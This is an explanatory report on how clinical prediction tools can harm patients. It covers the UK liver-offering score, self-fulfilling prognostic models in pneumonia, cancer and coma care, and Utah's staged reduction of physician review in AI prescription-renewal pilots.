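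The longer record is less clear. Before the change, 10% to 11% of adults died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list, according to NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*. In the years since, the share has ranged from 6% to 12%. About 950 adults join the list each year, so a fall from 10% to 6% would mean roughly 38 fewer such outcomes, but there was no improvement in the worst year. The pandemic disrupted some of these years. Narayanan and colleagues suspect that any gain came from better estimates of need, or from national sharing, which lets livers reach urgent patients in regions that used to have too few.

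Counting deaths also cannot show the harm from the five-year limit, because a death at 30 counts the same as a death at 65.

### Why a doctor cannot correct the ranking

The 30-year-old would probably live longer without a transplant than the 65-year-old, so his doctor has no reason to doubt the prediction about him. The formula errs in how it compares him with patients in other hospitals, whom she has never met. Even if she suspects the error, she cannot override the score. She can decline a liver that NHSBT offers to one of her patients, but she cannot choose who gets it instead, because it goes to the next person in the ranking.

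Some doctors knew too little about the score to object. The Financial Times reported in 2023 on Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old patient who learned of the score by accident. Her liver doctors lacked even basic knowledge of it, and there was no appeals process.

Doctors do choose who receives livers from donors whose hearts have stopped. NHSBT offers these livers to a transplant centre, which picks the patient. They accounted for 1,699 of the 6,623 transplants in the scheme's first 90 months. PSC Support's *NLOS*, a response to the official review of the scheme in September 2025, calls this arrangement a "lifeline" for some people with primary sclerosing cholangitis, a bile duct disease that often begins in early adulthood. But a centre can help only its own patients, and surgeons retrieve only 26% to 55% of these livers offered in a year, compared with 85% to 92% of those from brain-dead donors.

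### Remedies outside the model

Several groups already bypass the score. Patients who will not live long without a transplant come first, in order of waiting time, according to *Acceptance of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*. Of the livers that reach the ordinary adult list, NHSBT sends one in ten, chosen at random, to people with "variant syndromes", conditions whose burden a prediction of death does not capture. One such patient, quoted by PSC Support, waited two years with an itch so severe that sleep was almost impossible. The separate route guarantees these patients a share of the livers, but they may still wait a long time.

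The review committee recommended an appeals process, according to PSC Support. An appeal would help a patient whose circumstances the formula leaves out, but only if the patient knows that something is wrong. The committee therefore also proposed a public calculator. The surgeon Ewen Harrison and his team had already built one, and Meredith used it to find out how much her age counted against her.

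The committee also wanted a new target, a score based on need that would include quality of life and not use age "as an unadjusted variable". The existing score already comes close to measuring need, so the treatment of age may matter more than the change of name. The American and continental European systems do not rank patients by age. But if older patients do die sooner at the same severity of disease, ignoring age will mean that more of them die waiting.

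Narayanan and colleagues would rather collect longer follow-up data or add a constraint that keeps the age distribution of recipients close to what society considers fair. NHSBT could add such a constraint without waiting decades for data, but someone would have to decide which age distribution is fair.

Progress has been slow. The allocation policy that NHS Blood and Transplant (2025) put into effect in October 2025 lists two changes, one to the number of livers a centre may accept at once and one to the criteria for splitting a liver between patients. Manas (2025) announced in *Medical Director Bulletin* that the review was complete and that Ian Rowe, a co-author of the critique of the cancer scores, would lead its implementation with Lisa Mumford. PSC Support noted that some adjustments agreed more than five years earlier had still not taken effect.

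### Using a model only for the groups it serves well

In *The selective deployment of AI in healthcare* (2024), Robert Vandersluis and Julian Savulescu propose a more general way to handle models that do badly for some patients. Hospitals would use a model only for groups in which it is accurate enough, and give other patients usual care until the model improved. Their examples are software for breast cancer and melanoma, where the training data may include too few patients from some groups.

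Suppose 1,000 patients are ill, 900 from a group with plenty of training data and 100 from a group with little. Doctors miss 20% of cases in both groups. The software misses 10% in the larger group and 30% in the smaller.

| Who gets the software | Missed in the larger group | Missed in the smaller group | Total missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Everyone | 90 | 30 | 120 |
| Only the larger group | 90 | 20 | 110 |

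Selective use has the best overall result and leaves neither group worse off than under usual care. Holding the software back until it works for everyone would lead to 90 more missed cases in the larger group without helping the smaller group.

The main objection is about fairness, because the two groups used to have the same miss rate and the smaller group's is now twice the larger group's. If researchers neglected the smaller group in the past, it loses out again as a result. Vandersluis and Savulescu reply that hospitals should address past injustice by other means. They want hospitals to tell excluded patients why the software is not for them and offer them additional services, while developers urgently collect the missing data. This is convincing only if the services exist. In the example, a hospital could use the time the software saves to give the smaller group a second examination,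 which might close the gap.

Exclusion can also harm people indirectly. If doctors lose skill by relying on the software, they will give worse treatment to the 100 patients who still depend on usual care.

Another objection is that if nobody uses a model for a group, nobody will collect the data needed to improve it for that group, so a temporary exclusion could become permanent. Hospitals can partly avoid this by running the software on excluded patients without showing anyone the result, as Mass General Brigham did with Epic's sepsis model. This produces evidence about accuracy without exposing patients to the errors. But it costs money, and a developer that already sells to the larger group has little reason to pay. Vandersluis and Savulescu therefore want regulation, and public funding where necessary, to keep the exclusion short. A regulator could also set an end date for it.

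Deciding who belongs in an excluded group can be hard. In *Generalization—a key challenge for responsible AI in patient-facing clinical applications*, Goetz, Seedat and colleagues (2024) treat selective deployment as a response to the wider problem that models may fail on patients unlike those in their training data. Skin colour and sex are only rough guides to whether a patient resembles that data. Checking each patient's resemblance directly could exclude fewer people unnecessarily, although a model that abstains on this basis can still serve some groups worse than others.

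To be accurate enough for a group of patients, a model must also do better than the usual care that group would get, which for some patients is no care.

### Why a ranking cannot simply leave a group out

When a hospital stops using diagnostic software for one group, doctors diagnose those patients themselves and nobody else's diagnosis changes. But if NHSBT stopped scoring patients under 40, they would still need livers from the same donors as everyone else, so NHSBT would have to set some aside for them. Matching the number to their proportion of the waiting list would ignore how ill they were. Basing it on need would require a way to compare them with everyone else, which is what the score was meant to provide.

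An error in ranking one group of patients also affects the others. When the formula scored cancer patients too low, other patients got livers that might have gone to cancer patients, and correcting the scores reversed some of that advantage. Prasad and colleagues call transplantation "a zero-sum game" for this reason. Any remedy therefore needs a public decision about who should wait longer. This trade-off doesn't justify keeping a faulty score, since the existing ranking also harms some patients.

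NHSBT made such a decision about hearts on 2 December 2026. Children will get much higher priority for suitable hearts from adult donors, according to The News International's *NHS prioritises children for heart transplants after policy backlash* (2026), after doctors and families objected that children were waiting five times longer than adults. Unless more hearts become available, some adults will wait longer.

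## Predictions that change treatment and then come true

Like the UK liver formula, some earlier medical models treated a serious illness as good for survival. In the 1990s, US researchers built programs to predict which patients with pneumonia would die, and some of the programs learned that asthma lowers the risk. In the records, patients with asthma did die less often, but only because of how doctors had treated them.

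### Pneumonia patients with asthma

The programs were meant to help doctors decide whom to admit to hospital and whom to treat at home, which is cheaper and, for mild cases, safer. In *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997) used the records of 14,199 patients from 78 hospitals. About 11% of the patients had died. The researchers fitted eight kinds of model to 9,847 of the patients, using up to 46 facts about each, and tested the models on the other 4,352. Among the 30% of patients that a model rated most likely to survive, fewer than 1.5% died. The eight models' error rates were within one percentage point of each other.

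All of these patients had been in hospital, so the records could not show what would have happened to them at home. Cooper and colleagues had to assume that a patient with a very low risk of dying in hospital would also have a very low risk at home. That assumption fails for patients with asthma. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) explains that doctors usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care. This care worked so well that they died at a lower rate than pneumonia patients in general, although their risk would have been much higher without hospital care.

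The most accurate candidate was a neural network. On one data set its AUC was 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that adds up a weight for each fact about the patient. On the 14,199 patients, the gap was only about 0.02. The team found the asthma rule in a less accurate program that learned if-then rules, and assumed the network had learned it too. They could have corrected the network for asthma, for example by retraining it without asthma patients. But nobody could see what the network had learned, so they did not know what else was wrong with it. Pregnant women, for instance, might also have received more intensive care and so appeared to be at low risk. The team chose to use logistic regression on patients instead, in which they could correct the asthma rule by changing one weight.

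Their caution turned out to be justified. Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues fitted a more flexible model to the same 14,199 patients. Doctors can read this model because it has a graph for each input, showing how much each value raises or lowers the risk. Its AUC was 0.857, against 0.843 for logistic regression. It found the asthma rule again, but an expert could delete that graph or redraw it so that asthma raised the risk. The model also rated patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain as lower risk, probably because they too had received earlier and more aggressive care. The rule-based program had missed the chest-pain pattern, but Caruana believes that the neural network had learned it, according to AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*.

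Editing a model in this way has limits. The expert has to notice that a rule is implausible, then use judgement to set the new value, because the records don't show how much risk asthma adds. If developers delete the input and retrain the model, it may relearn part of the false rule from related inputs such as wheezing. Ordinary accuracy tests don't help, because they use the same kind of records, in which asthma patients did survive more often, so a corrected model may well score slightly worse. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, notes that the unedited model works well for health insurers, who presumably want to know what will happen under current practice. The model needs repair before a doctor uses it to choose a treatment.

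If a hospital had used the unedited model, the mistake would at least have been visible, because patients with a low predicted risk would have died at home. Other models can do as much harm and still look accurate.

### A harmful model that stays accurate

*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) defines a model as *harmful* if some group of patients does worse once doctors use it to decide on treatment. A harmful model can also be *self-fulfilling*, which the paper defines as having an AUC that stays the same or rises after doctors start using it.

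Their example is a hypothetical medical centre that gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer. The treatment has side effects, so the centre decides to reserve it for patients likely to live longest. Researchers use the centre's records to build a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour was growing. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so the centre stops treating them. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy than slow-growing ones.

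Suppose that, of 1,000 patients, half have slow-growing tumours and half have fast-growing ones. Of those with slow-growing tumours, 60% live at least six months with or without radiotherapy. Of those with fast-growing tumours, 40% live that long with radiotherapy and 20% without it.

| | Everyone treated | Only slow-growing tumours treated |
|---|---|---|
| Alive at six months, slow-growing | 300 of 500 | 300 of 500 |
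| Alive at six months, fast-growing | 200 of 500 | 100 of 500 |
| Deaths within six months | 500 | 600 |
| AUC | 0.60 | 0.71 |

Van Amsterdam and colleagues show that when a model has a single yes-or-no input, its AUC is the average of its sensitivity and specificity. Here, those two measures are the share of survivors who had slow-growing tumours, which rose from 60% to 75%, and the share of deaths that were in patients with fast-growing tumours, which rose from 60% to 67%. Withholding radiotherapy widened the survival gap between patients with slow-growing and fast-growing tumours, so the model's AUC rose even though 100 more patients died.

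This can happen with ordinary treatment effects. Van Amsterdam and colleagues simulated such effects and found harmful models whose AUC rose by more than 0.1. They also considered two groups of patients who all used to get the treatment, and proved that if it helps the group with the worse predicted outcome, withholding it from that group harms them and raises the AUC, however accurate the model was at the start.

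The AUC can mislead in the other direction too. If doctors use a model to find high-risk patients and then treat them successfully, fewer of those patients have the bad outcome and the AUC falls. A hospital might then withdraw a model that was helping. What a change in the AUC means depends on who got the treatment before and who gets it now:

| Treated before launch | Treated after launch | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
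|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | Patients expected to do well | Harm | Benefit |
| Nobody | Patients expected to do well | Benefit | Harm |
| Everyone | Patients expected to do badly | Benefit | Harm |
| Nobody | Patients expected to do badly | Harm | Benefit |

The asthma model belongs in the third row. Every patient in the records had been in hospital, but the program would have reserved hospital care for those it rated high-risk, and its AUC would have fallen as asthma patients died at home. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend the table only for looking back at models that hospitals adopted without proper evaluation. The table assumes just two groups and that doctors previously treated everyone or no one, but few hospitals treat patients so uniformly.

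Calibration is a more useful warning sign than the AUC. The radiotherapy model was calibrated on the old records, where its predicted survival rates of 60% and 40% matched the true rates. After launch, only 20% of patients with fast-growing tumours survive, so a calibration check would reveal the change. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model calibrated before launch stays calibrated only if it changes nobody's treatment, or changes it only where the treatment has no effect on the outcome. They conclude that a model calibrated both before and after launch is "not useful" for treatment decisions.

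That claim is too strong. If the centre had stopped radiotherapy for slow-growing tumours instead, survival would have stayed at 60% and 40% and the model would have stayed calibrated, but 500 patients would have avoided the side effects of a treatment that did not lengthen their lives. Reducing such overtreatment was the centre's original aim. The theorem covers only the outcome that the model predicts, which here is survival.

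Retraining the model on recent records, the usual response to poor calibration, would hide the harm here. The new model would give patients with fast-growing tumours a 20% chance of survival, which is correct as long as nobody treats them. It would have perfect calibration and an AUC of 0.71, but 100 more patients in every 1,000 would die than under the old policy.

### Coma after cardiac arrest

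Intensive care doctors make such predictions about patients who remain in a coma after cardiac arrest because their brains went without oxygen. If tests suggest severe brain damage, the doctors and the family may decide to stop life support. Mertens, King and colleagues (2021), in *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?*, point out that the patient then dies whether or not the tests were right. They accept that the decision can be reasonable, and are mainly concerned with what doctors can learn from it. Doctors eventually see the mistake if a test wrongly predicts recovery, because they continue treatment, but if it wrongly predicts a poor outcome, they stop treatment and the death seems to confirm the test.

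One standard test checks whether the brain responds to an electrical signal applied to the patient's wrist. Mertens and colleagues cite an estimate that the test gives a poor prognosis to 7.7% of patients who could recover. Suppose 300 of 1,000 patients in a coma would recover with continued treatment. The test would give 23 of them a poor prognosis. If doctors stopped treatment whenever the result was poor, all 23 would die, and the hospital's records would show no false alarms.

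New software can inherit these hidden errors. Physics World's *AI predicts coma outcome from EEG trace* describes a Dutch algorithm that predicts recovery from recordings of the brain's electrical activity and matched the results of trained specialists. Suppose a better algorithm correctly predicted recovery for the 23 patients. Even if no doctor saw its output, the patients would still die because doctors acted on the older test, and the study would count 23 errors against the algorithm. An algorithm trained on those records would learn to predict death for similar patients.

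If the treating doctors know a new test's results, the test can also cause the deaths that appear to confirm it. Mertens and colleagues cite a review in which only 9 of 73 studies reported keeping the results from the treating doctors.

Elmer, Coppler and colleagues (2025), in *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest*, studied 1,431 patients who had died at one US centre after doctors limited or withdrew life support, or from organ failure or another cardiac arrest. At least three experts, from a panel of 38, reviewed each case and estimated the patient's chance of waking and leaving hospital alive if treatment had continued. In 64% of cases at least one expert put the chance at 1% or more, and in 16% all the experts reviewing the case did. In 14% of cases at least one expert put it at 10% or more.

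These estimates are opinions, and the experts knew that the patients had died, which may have lowered the estimates. The median estimate was below 1%, so continued treatment would probably not have saved most of these patients. But in 48% of cases the experts disagreed about whether the chance reached 1%, so one doctor's confidence in a poor prognosis is weak evidence that the prognosis is right.

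### Why the usual safeguards miss the harm

A doctor who reviews the radiotherapy model's output will find nothing to correct, because patients with fast-growing tumours do die sooner. The mistake is to conclude that they should not get treatment. A doctor who knows how these tumours respond to radiotherapy could object to the centre's policy, but not to the prediction for her patient.

In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study suggesting potential patient harms*, the computer scientist Catherine Menon argues that human oversight is necessary when predictions like these guide treatment. That is reasonable if the people overseeing the model know what the treatment does for each group. If they judge the model by what happens to their patients, each death it predicted will make it seem more reliable. The hospital also cannot measure how many wrong predictions its reviewers catch, because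 the ones they miss come true and then look correct.

Deferring uncertain cases to a doctor doesn't protect a patient whose death the software predicts with high confidence. Deferral may even become less protective over time. A hospital that sets the confidence threshold from past errors will find none among the patients who died after it withheld treatment, so it may let the software decide more cases alone. Having a second doctor recheck a random sample of the confident decisions, as a hospital can do with scans, doesn't help, because the doctor can't tell whether a patient who died after treatment stopped would have recovered if it had continued.

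According to van Amsterdam and colleagues, the FDA and the European Medicines Agency recommend monitoring that concentrates on how well a model predicts. To detect this kind of harm, a hospital would also have to track who gets treatment and how each group fares. In the radiotherapy example, this tracking would reveal the fall in survival from 40% to 20%. Smaller effects would be hard to distinguish from those of other changes in care over the same period.

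### How common the problem is

Nobody has measured how often prediction models cause this kind of harm. Van Amsterdam and colleagues rely on proofs, simulations and a hypothetical case, with no patient data. They name one real practice that carries the risk, using prognostic scores in small cell lung cancer to avoid treating patients expected to do badly, but they don't show that these scores have harmed anyone.

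Ian Simpson, a professor of biomedical informatics at Edinburgh, told the Science Media Centre that models of this type are "not that widely used" in the NHS. He also thought the problem was less acute for diagnostic software, whose errors are mostly ordinary false alarms and missed cases. His second point applies to breast and eye screening systems, since a scan result does not change whether the patient already has the disease. It applies less to the liver-offering score, which predicts survival and is used to decide who gets treated.

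Ewen Harrison, whose team built the public calculator for the liver score, said the issues were real for AI development in the UK. He described a hypothetical hospital that buys a tool to predict recovery after knee replacement, intending to find the patients who would benefit most from intensive rehabilitation. Because it is short of rehabilitation staff, the hospital gives this care to those with the best predicted recovery. The others get fewer physiotherapy sessions and recover slowly, as predicted. The staff shortage makes the tool harmful without any change to the software.

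### Predicting the effect of treatment

The most direct remedy is to predict each patient's outcome under each treatment. For a fast-growing tumour, the model would predict a 40% chance of survival with radiotherapy and 20% without it. For a slow-growing one, it would predict 60% either way. The centre would then know which patients benefit from radiotherapy.

It could not get these figures from its own records, because it had treated everyone. Van Amsterdam and colleagues say that such models need either large randomised trials or records of everything that influenced both the choice of treatment and the outcome. Cooper and colleagues planned to use data on pneumonia patients treated at home as well as in hospital. But doctors tend to send the milder cases home, so a model that lacks one of the signs they used to decide will make home treatment look safer than it is.

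To check predictions about coma patients, researchers need cases in which treatment continued despite a poor prognosis. Some have looked for these cases in places where law or custom prevents doctors from withdrawing life support. Elmer and colleagues caution that doctors there may still give less intensive treatment to patients they expect to do badly.

The method also depends on choosing the right outcome. The liver score already compares survival with and without a transplant, but its five-year limit disadvantaged younger patients.

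### Testing the policy in a trial

A randomised trial can test the model together with how doctors respond to its predictions. Van Amsterdam and colleagues favour a *cluster randomised trial*, in which researchers give a random selection of doctors access to the model and compare their patients' outcomes with those of the other doctors' patients. Cooper and colleagues proposed a similar trial of a pneumonia program in 1997. The program would succeed if doctors who had it treated more patients at home than doctors who did not, and their patients did at least as well. Doctors would still decide where to treat each patient, so the trial would avoid sending patients home at random, which would have been unethical.

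A trial needs more patients to detect a smaller harm. With conventional statistical settings, it would need roughly 400 patients in each arm to detect the rise in deaths from 50% to 60% in the radiotherapy example, and about 15,000 in each arm to rule out a rise from 11% to 12% among pneumonia patients. Both figures would be higher if researchers randomised doctors rather than patients, because patients of the same doctor tend to have similar outcomes.

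A trial like this compares the new policy with usual care, so it can't reveal an error that both share. If doctors in both arms stop life support because of the same older test, patients for whom the test is wrong die in both arms.

### Restricting the model or not using it

A hospital could use a model's predictions to justify giving extra care but never to justify withholding care. This rule would have protected the patients with fast-growing tumours, but it would have defeated the purpose of the pneumonia model, which was to spare low-risk patients a hospital stay.

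A narrower ban would cover only withholding treatment from patients because the model predicts they will do badly. When these patients die untreated, nobody is surprised, even if the prediction was wrong. If a hospital withholds care from patients expected to do well, a wrong prediction leads to an unexpected death, which staff can notice and investigate. The narrower ban would therefore not have prevented the asthma error, but the hospital could have found it. Neither ban is enough when treatment is scarce, as with donated livers.

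Decisions about life support cannot be postponed indefinitely, but a fixed waiting period before withdrawal could reveal some wrong predictions. At Elmer's centre, half of the withdrawals for a poor neurological prognosis happened within 76 hours of cardiac arrest, but a quarter of the patients who recovered took more than 91 hours to wake. A longer wait would give more patients the chance to wake, but others would spend extra days in intensive care without recovering, and some might survive in a condition they would not have wanted.

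The remaining option is not to use the model. The pneumonia team chose this for the neural network and gave up little accuracy on the 14,199 patients. The case for not using a model is strongest when a wrong prediction could lead doctors to withhold a treatment that works, the harm is irreversible, and nobody has reliable data on how patients do with continued treatment. An algorithm that recommends stopping life support after cardiac arrest comes close to meeting all three conditions.

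Doctors also make self-fulfilling predictions in usual care, so not using the algorithm protects patients only if it would do more harm than doctors do now. One reason to expect more harm from the algorithm is that doctors disagree with each other. Some continue treatment when others would stop, and a few of their patients recover, which is how researchers know that even the best tests are sometimes wrong. If every hospital followed the same algorithm, fewer of these patients would recover, and the algorithm's mistakes would be harder to discover.

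## Prescription renewals in Utah: human review withdrawn in stages

Utah is already testing a limited form of the AI prescribing that prompted Gershenson's article. On 6 January 2026 the state announced that software from the company Doctronic would renew existing prescriptions for people with chronic conditions (Utah Department of Commerce, *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals*, 2026). At first a physician approves every renewal. Later, physicians will review renewals only after the pharmacy has received them, and eventually they will review only a sample. Full human review is meant to be temporary, and the reviewers' findings help the state decide when to reduce it.

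### What the agreement allows

Utah law lets the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy waive licensing rules for companies that want to test AI. The *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which both sides signed in October 2025, sets the terms for Doctronic. It runs for 12 months and can be extended once, by up to 12 more.

The software may renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. It may not start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. The original list of permitted drugs has 192 entries, including vitamins, contraceptives, antidepressants, diabetes tablets and blood thinners. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the list leaves out injections, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. The last exclusion is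 loose, because the memo says that kidney tests are relevant to metformin, a diabetes drug on the list, and proposes blood tests for patients taking chlorthalidone, a blood-pressure drug also on the list.

A patient first proves her identity and sends a photograph of the pill bottle or label. The software compares the photograph with Surescripts, a national database of prescriptions. It then asks how she takes the drug and for what condition, whether it is working, and whether she has side effects, new symptoms or allergies. It also asks about other drugs and supplements, recent changes in her health, and whether she has had the recommended laboratory tests.

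The software must pass the case to a physician if:

- the database shows a newer prescription with a different dose or schedule;
- the information conflicts;
- the case is too complex or falls outside clinical guidelines;
- the patient's condition suggests that the drug may be causing complications;
- the patient or the pharmacist asks for a physician.

The agreement combines restricted use, deferral and human review. In Phase 1, which covers the first 250 patients, a physician reviews each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. In Phase 2, which covers the next 1,000 patients, physicians review every decision afterwards. In Phase 3, they review 5% to 10% of renewals each month.

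The agreement lists what Doctronic must measure in each phase, such as how often physicians agree with the software, but sets no minimum score for moving to the next phase. Either side may end the pilot at any time for any reason, and the agreement lapses if Doctronic breaks its obligations and has no adequate plan to correct the breach. Officials can therefore act quickly, but the agreement doesn't require them to stop the pilot after any set number of injuries.

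The agreement doesn't require Doctronic to carry its malpractice insurance either. The company calls its policy the first of its kind, according to Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*. Yet its terms of service stated that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice", and in May the state proposed removing that clause.

### What the reviewing physicians found

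In May 2026 the state published results from the pilot's first five months. The figures below come from TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*.

| The software's decision | Share of cases | Physicians who agreed | Physicians who disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommend renewal | 72% | 91% | 9% wanted more information, such as laboratory results |
| Pass to a physician | 28% | 69% | 31% thought this overly cautious |

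Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* calls the sample small, but neither outlet gives the number of cases. If there had been 250 cases, the software would have recommended renewal in 180, and physicians would have wanted more information in about 16.

A higher figure of 97% has also circulated. *Doc in a Box* (2026), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, cites it and calls the results "very reasonable". According to Fierce Healthcare, when the first physician wanted more information, a second physician reviewed the case and usually approved the renewal. The 97% counts every case that either physician approved.

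Second physicians reviewed only the cases that the first physician had questioned, so their review could only raise the agreement rate. They cleared six of the nine percentage points in dispute. If they had reviewed every case and been as strict as the first physicians, they would also have wanted more information in 9% of cases. Three of those nine points would be cases the first physician had also questioned, and six would be cases the first physician had approved. Both physicians would then have approved 85% of the renewals. The 91% is the fairer summary, since it reflects one physician's view of each case.

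The second reviews also give a rough estimate of how often reviewers object to sound renewals. If the second physician was always right, the first reviewers objected to about 6% of them. These objections probably meant a delay or an extra blood test for the patient. A long enough delay could harm a patient who needs the drug every day.

All the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, judging recommendations the software had already made. Both facts could have raised the agreement rate. The state has since started an independent evaluation. State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the state's medical board, reports that the reviewers agreed with the software as often as they agreed with each other. That suggests the software's decisions are within the normal range of medical opinion, but this comparison depends on the same reviewers.

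Doctronic also used a published scale to rate how dangerous each disagreement was. About three months into the pilot, the company had classed all the cases it reported as "no risk", "minor risk" or "minor-to-moderate risk", according to *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status page from the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. Neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. The ratings cover only cases in which a physician objected, so a dangerous renewal that both the software and the physician approved would have no rating.

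### What agreement does not show about patients' health

The physicians judged each renewal from the information the software had gathered, which consists of the patient's answers and a record of past prescriptions, without recent blood tests or blood-pressure readings. Two patients taking the same drug can give identical answers even though one has failing kidneys and doesn't know it. If the software and the physician approve both renewals, both count as successes in the state's data.

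Having more information about each patient would reduce this overlap between patients, though adding reviewers would not. In the memo, the office considers requiring Doctronic to obtain each patient's medical record or arrange a free video appointment before it renews a drug. It recommends a weaker rule, under which the company must offer both but the patient may decline. The office argues that a strict requirement would shut out many people who have no regular doctor, a group that makes up about 22% of Utah adults by one estimate. It also argues that the strict rule would add little safety, partly because a physician reviews every renewal in Phase 1, a reason that will no longer apply when Phase 1 ends.

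The memo is more persuasive about usual care. A doctor covering for a colleague often approves renewals from a queue without looking closely at recent results, and Utah pharmacists can already give an emergency refill without asking the prescriber. A physician's approval is therefore a fairly undemanding standard, and the software could match it while leaving many patients on the wrong drug. But the memo concedes that a patient's past results matter most in long-term illness, which is what Doctronic treats.

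Usual care also gives the patient's own doctor a chance to notice a problem. Doctronic doesn't alert that doctor to a renewal, according to Managed Healthcare Executive (2026), though it sends the data to Surescripts, where doctors' record systems can retrieve them. The agreement limits how many renewals a patient can get before having to see a clinician.

The software could still improve patients' health, because people who run out of a drug often stop taking it. The memo cites an estimate that failure to take prescribed drugs is associated with about 125,000 deaths a year in the United States. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 patients would have run out without the software, and that a gap in treatment seriously harms 2% of those who have one. The software would prevent two serious harms, so it would be worth using even if it caused one. Nobody knows the real numbers. The office's status page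 says there is no robust evidence of benefit yet, because most measurements of benefit come in later phases. The agreement also doesn't require a comparison group of patients who renew in the usual way.

### The call to suspend the pilot

On 20 April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) recommended that the state suspend the program immediately. The board, which advises the state on licensing doctors, had learned of the agreement only after the system went live. It argued that every renewal requires a clinician to reassess the patient, because otherwise people may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. Eleven of its 14 members signed the recommendation. The chair, Alan Smith, later gave the example of blood thinners, which become dangerous if a patient develops a stomach ulcer. "Just because something was prescribed before does not mean it's appropriate now," he said in The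 Philadelphia Inquirer's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026).

The state refused the next day. Officials replied in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch, and that the state could change or cancel the pilot if it missed its safety benchmarks. Their main reason was that a physician was reviewing every renewal, so the pilot was "already operating safely at the standard of care". This answers the call for immediate suspension fairly well, but not the board's argument about what happens when that review ends. The American College of Physicians raised that argument again in a June letter.

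In response to the criticism, the office proposed in its May memo to remove flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, from the list and to add safeguards for three drugs that prevent blood clots (apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel). Before each renewal, the software would ask about signs of bleeding, recent use of certain painkillers, and planned operations, and any "yes" would send the case to a physician. Patients would also need current laboratory results on file and regular visits to a physician. These tests and visits would provide information the software lacks, so they should lower the risk more than a second review of the same answers. The proposal doesn't mention ticagrelor, another anti-clotting drug on the original list.

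The US Food and Drug Administration has stayed out of the dispute. A spokesperson told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the agency had not authorised any AI chatbot and was "committed to encouraging medical innovation" while keeping safety central. Utah and Doctronic regard renewing prescriptions as the practice of medicine, which states regulate. Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, argues that the software meets the definition of a medical device in FDA guidance. That argument becomes stronger from Phase 2, because the exemption for software that a doctor can check would hardly apply once renewals reach the pharmacy before any physician has seen them.

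### How much a clean record proves

In October 2026, Utah went beyond renewals and approved a pilot in which software from Nolla Health may write new prescriptions for acne, choosing from a short list of creams and other skin treatments. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes three stages of review. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, physicians review decisions afterwards for the next 400, and from then on they check a weekly sample.

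Whether 100 or 250 patients are enough depends on how rare the harm is. According to the *rule of three*, if no serious harm occurs in n cases, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n. If the true rate is p, the chance of n harmless cases in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, and statisticians conventionally rule out rates that would make it any lower. For example, an AI that seriously harmed 3% of patients would still have about a 5% chance of seriously harming none of 100 patients.

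| Point in the pilot | Patients so far | Highest rate of serious harm not ruled out |
|---|---|---|
| Nolla, when approval in advance ends | 100 | 3% |
| Doctronic, when approval in advance ends | 250 | 1.2% |
| Nolla, when review of every decision ends | 500 | 0.6% |
| Doctronic, when review of every decision ends | 1,250 | 0.24% |

These are upper limits, and the true rates may be far lower. But the table's limits are too low for the software acting alone, because they include patients whose prescriptions a physician approved, and some of those patients may have been unharmed only because the physician stopped a mistake. Counting only the later patients leaves 400 for Nolla and 1,000 for Doctronic, and raises the limits to 0.75% and 0.3%. If Doctronic's software again passes 28% of cases to a physician, it will decide only about 720 of the 1,000 itself, and its limit rises to 0.4%.

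The state could instead count the serious mistakes that physicians find during Phase 1, whether or not those mistakes would have reached a patient. That count would leave out any mistakes the physicians miss. If they notice one in three, as in the experiment with drafted messages to patients, finding none among 250 patients rules out only rates above 3.6%. Reviews soon after a renewal also can't detect harm that takes months to appear. The agreement requires Doctronic to report bad outcomes it learns of, but a patient who bleeds three months later may never tell the company.

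A low average rate can also hide a high rate for one dangerous drug. If 2% of Doctronic's first 1,250 patients take a blood thinner, that is 25 people, and a clean record among them rules out only rates above 12%. Nolla's narrow list is an advantage here, because each patient's result is better evidence of the next patient's risk. The harm from a wrong acne cream is also usually minor, and the patient can see it and stop using the cream. An upper bound of 3% on the rate of serious harm would be alarming for blood thinners, but for acne creams there is good reason to think, before the pilot begins, that the true rate is much lower.

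For renewals, moving from Phase 1 to Phase 2 is a fairly small step if the reviews are prompt. The patient has usually been taking the drug already, so a physician who spots a problem within a day or two can often cancel the renewal before it does harm. Under the agreement, physicians will review every Phase 2 decision, but Fierce Healthcare reports that the company will sample 10% of cases. With 1,000 patients, the limit would be 0.3% if every decision is reviewed and 3% if 10% are sampled.

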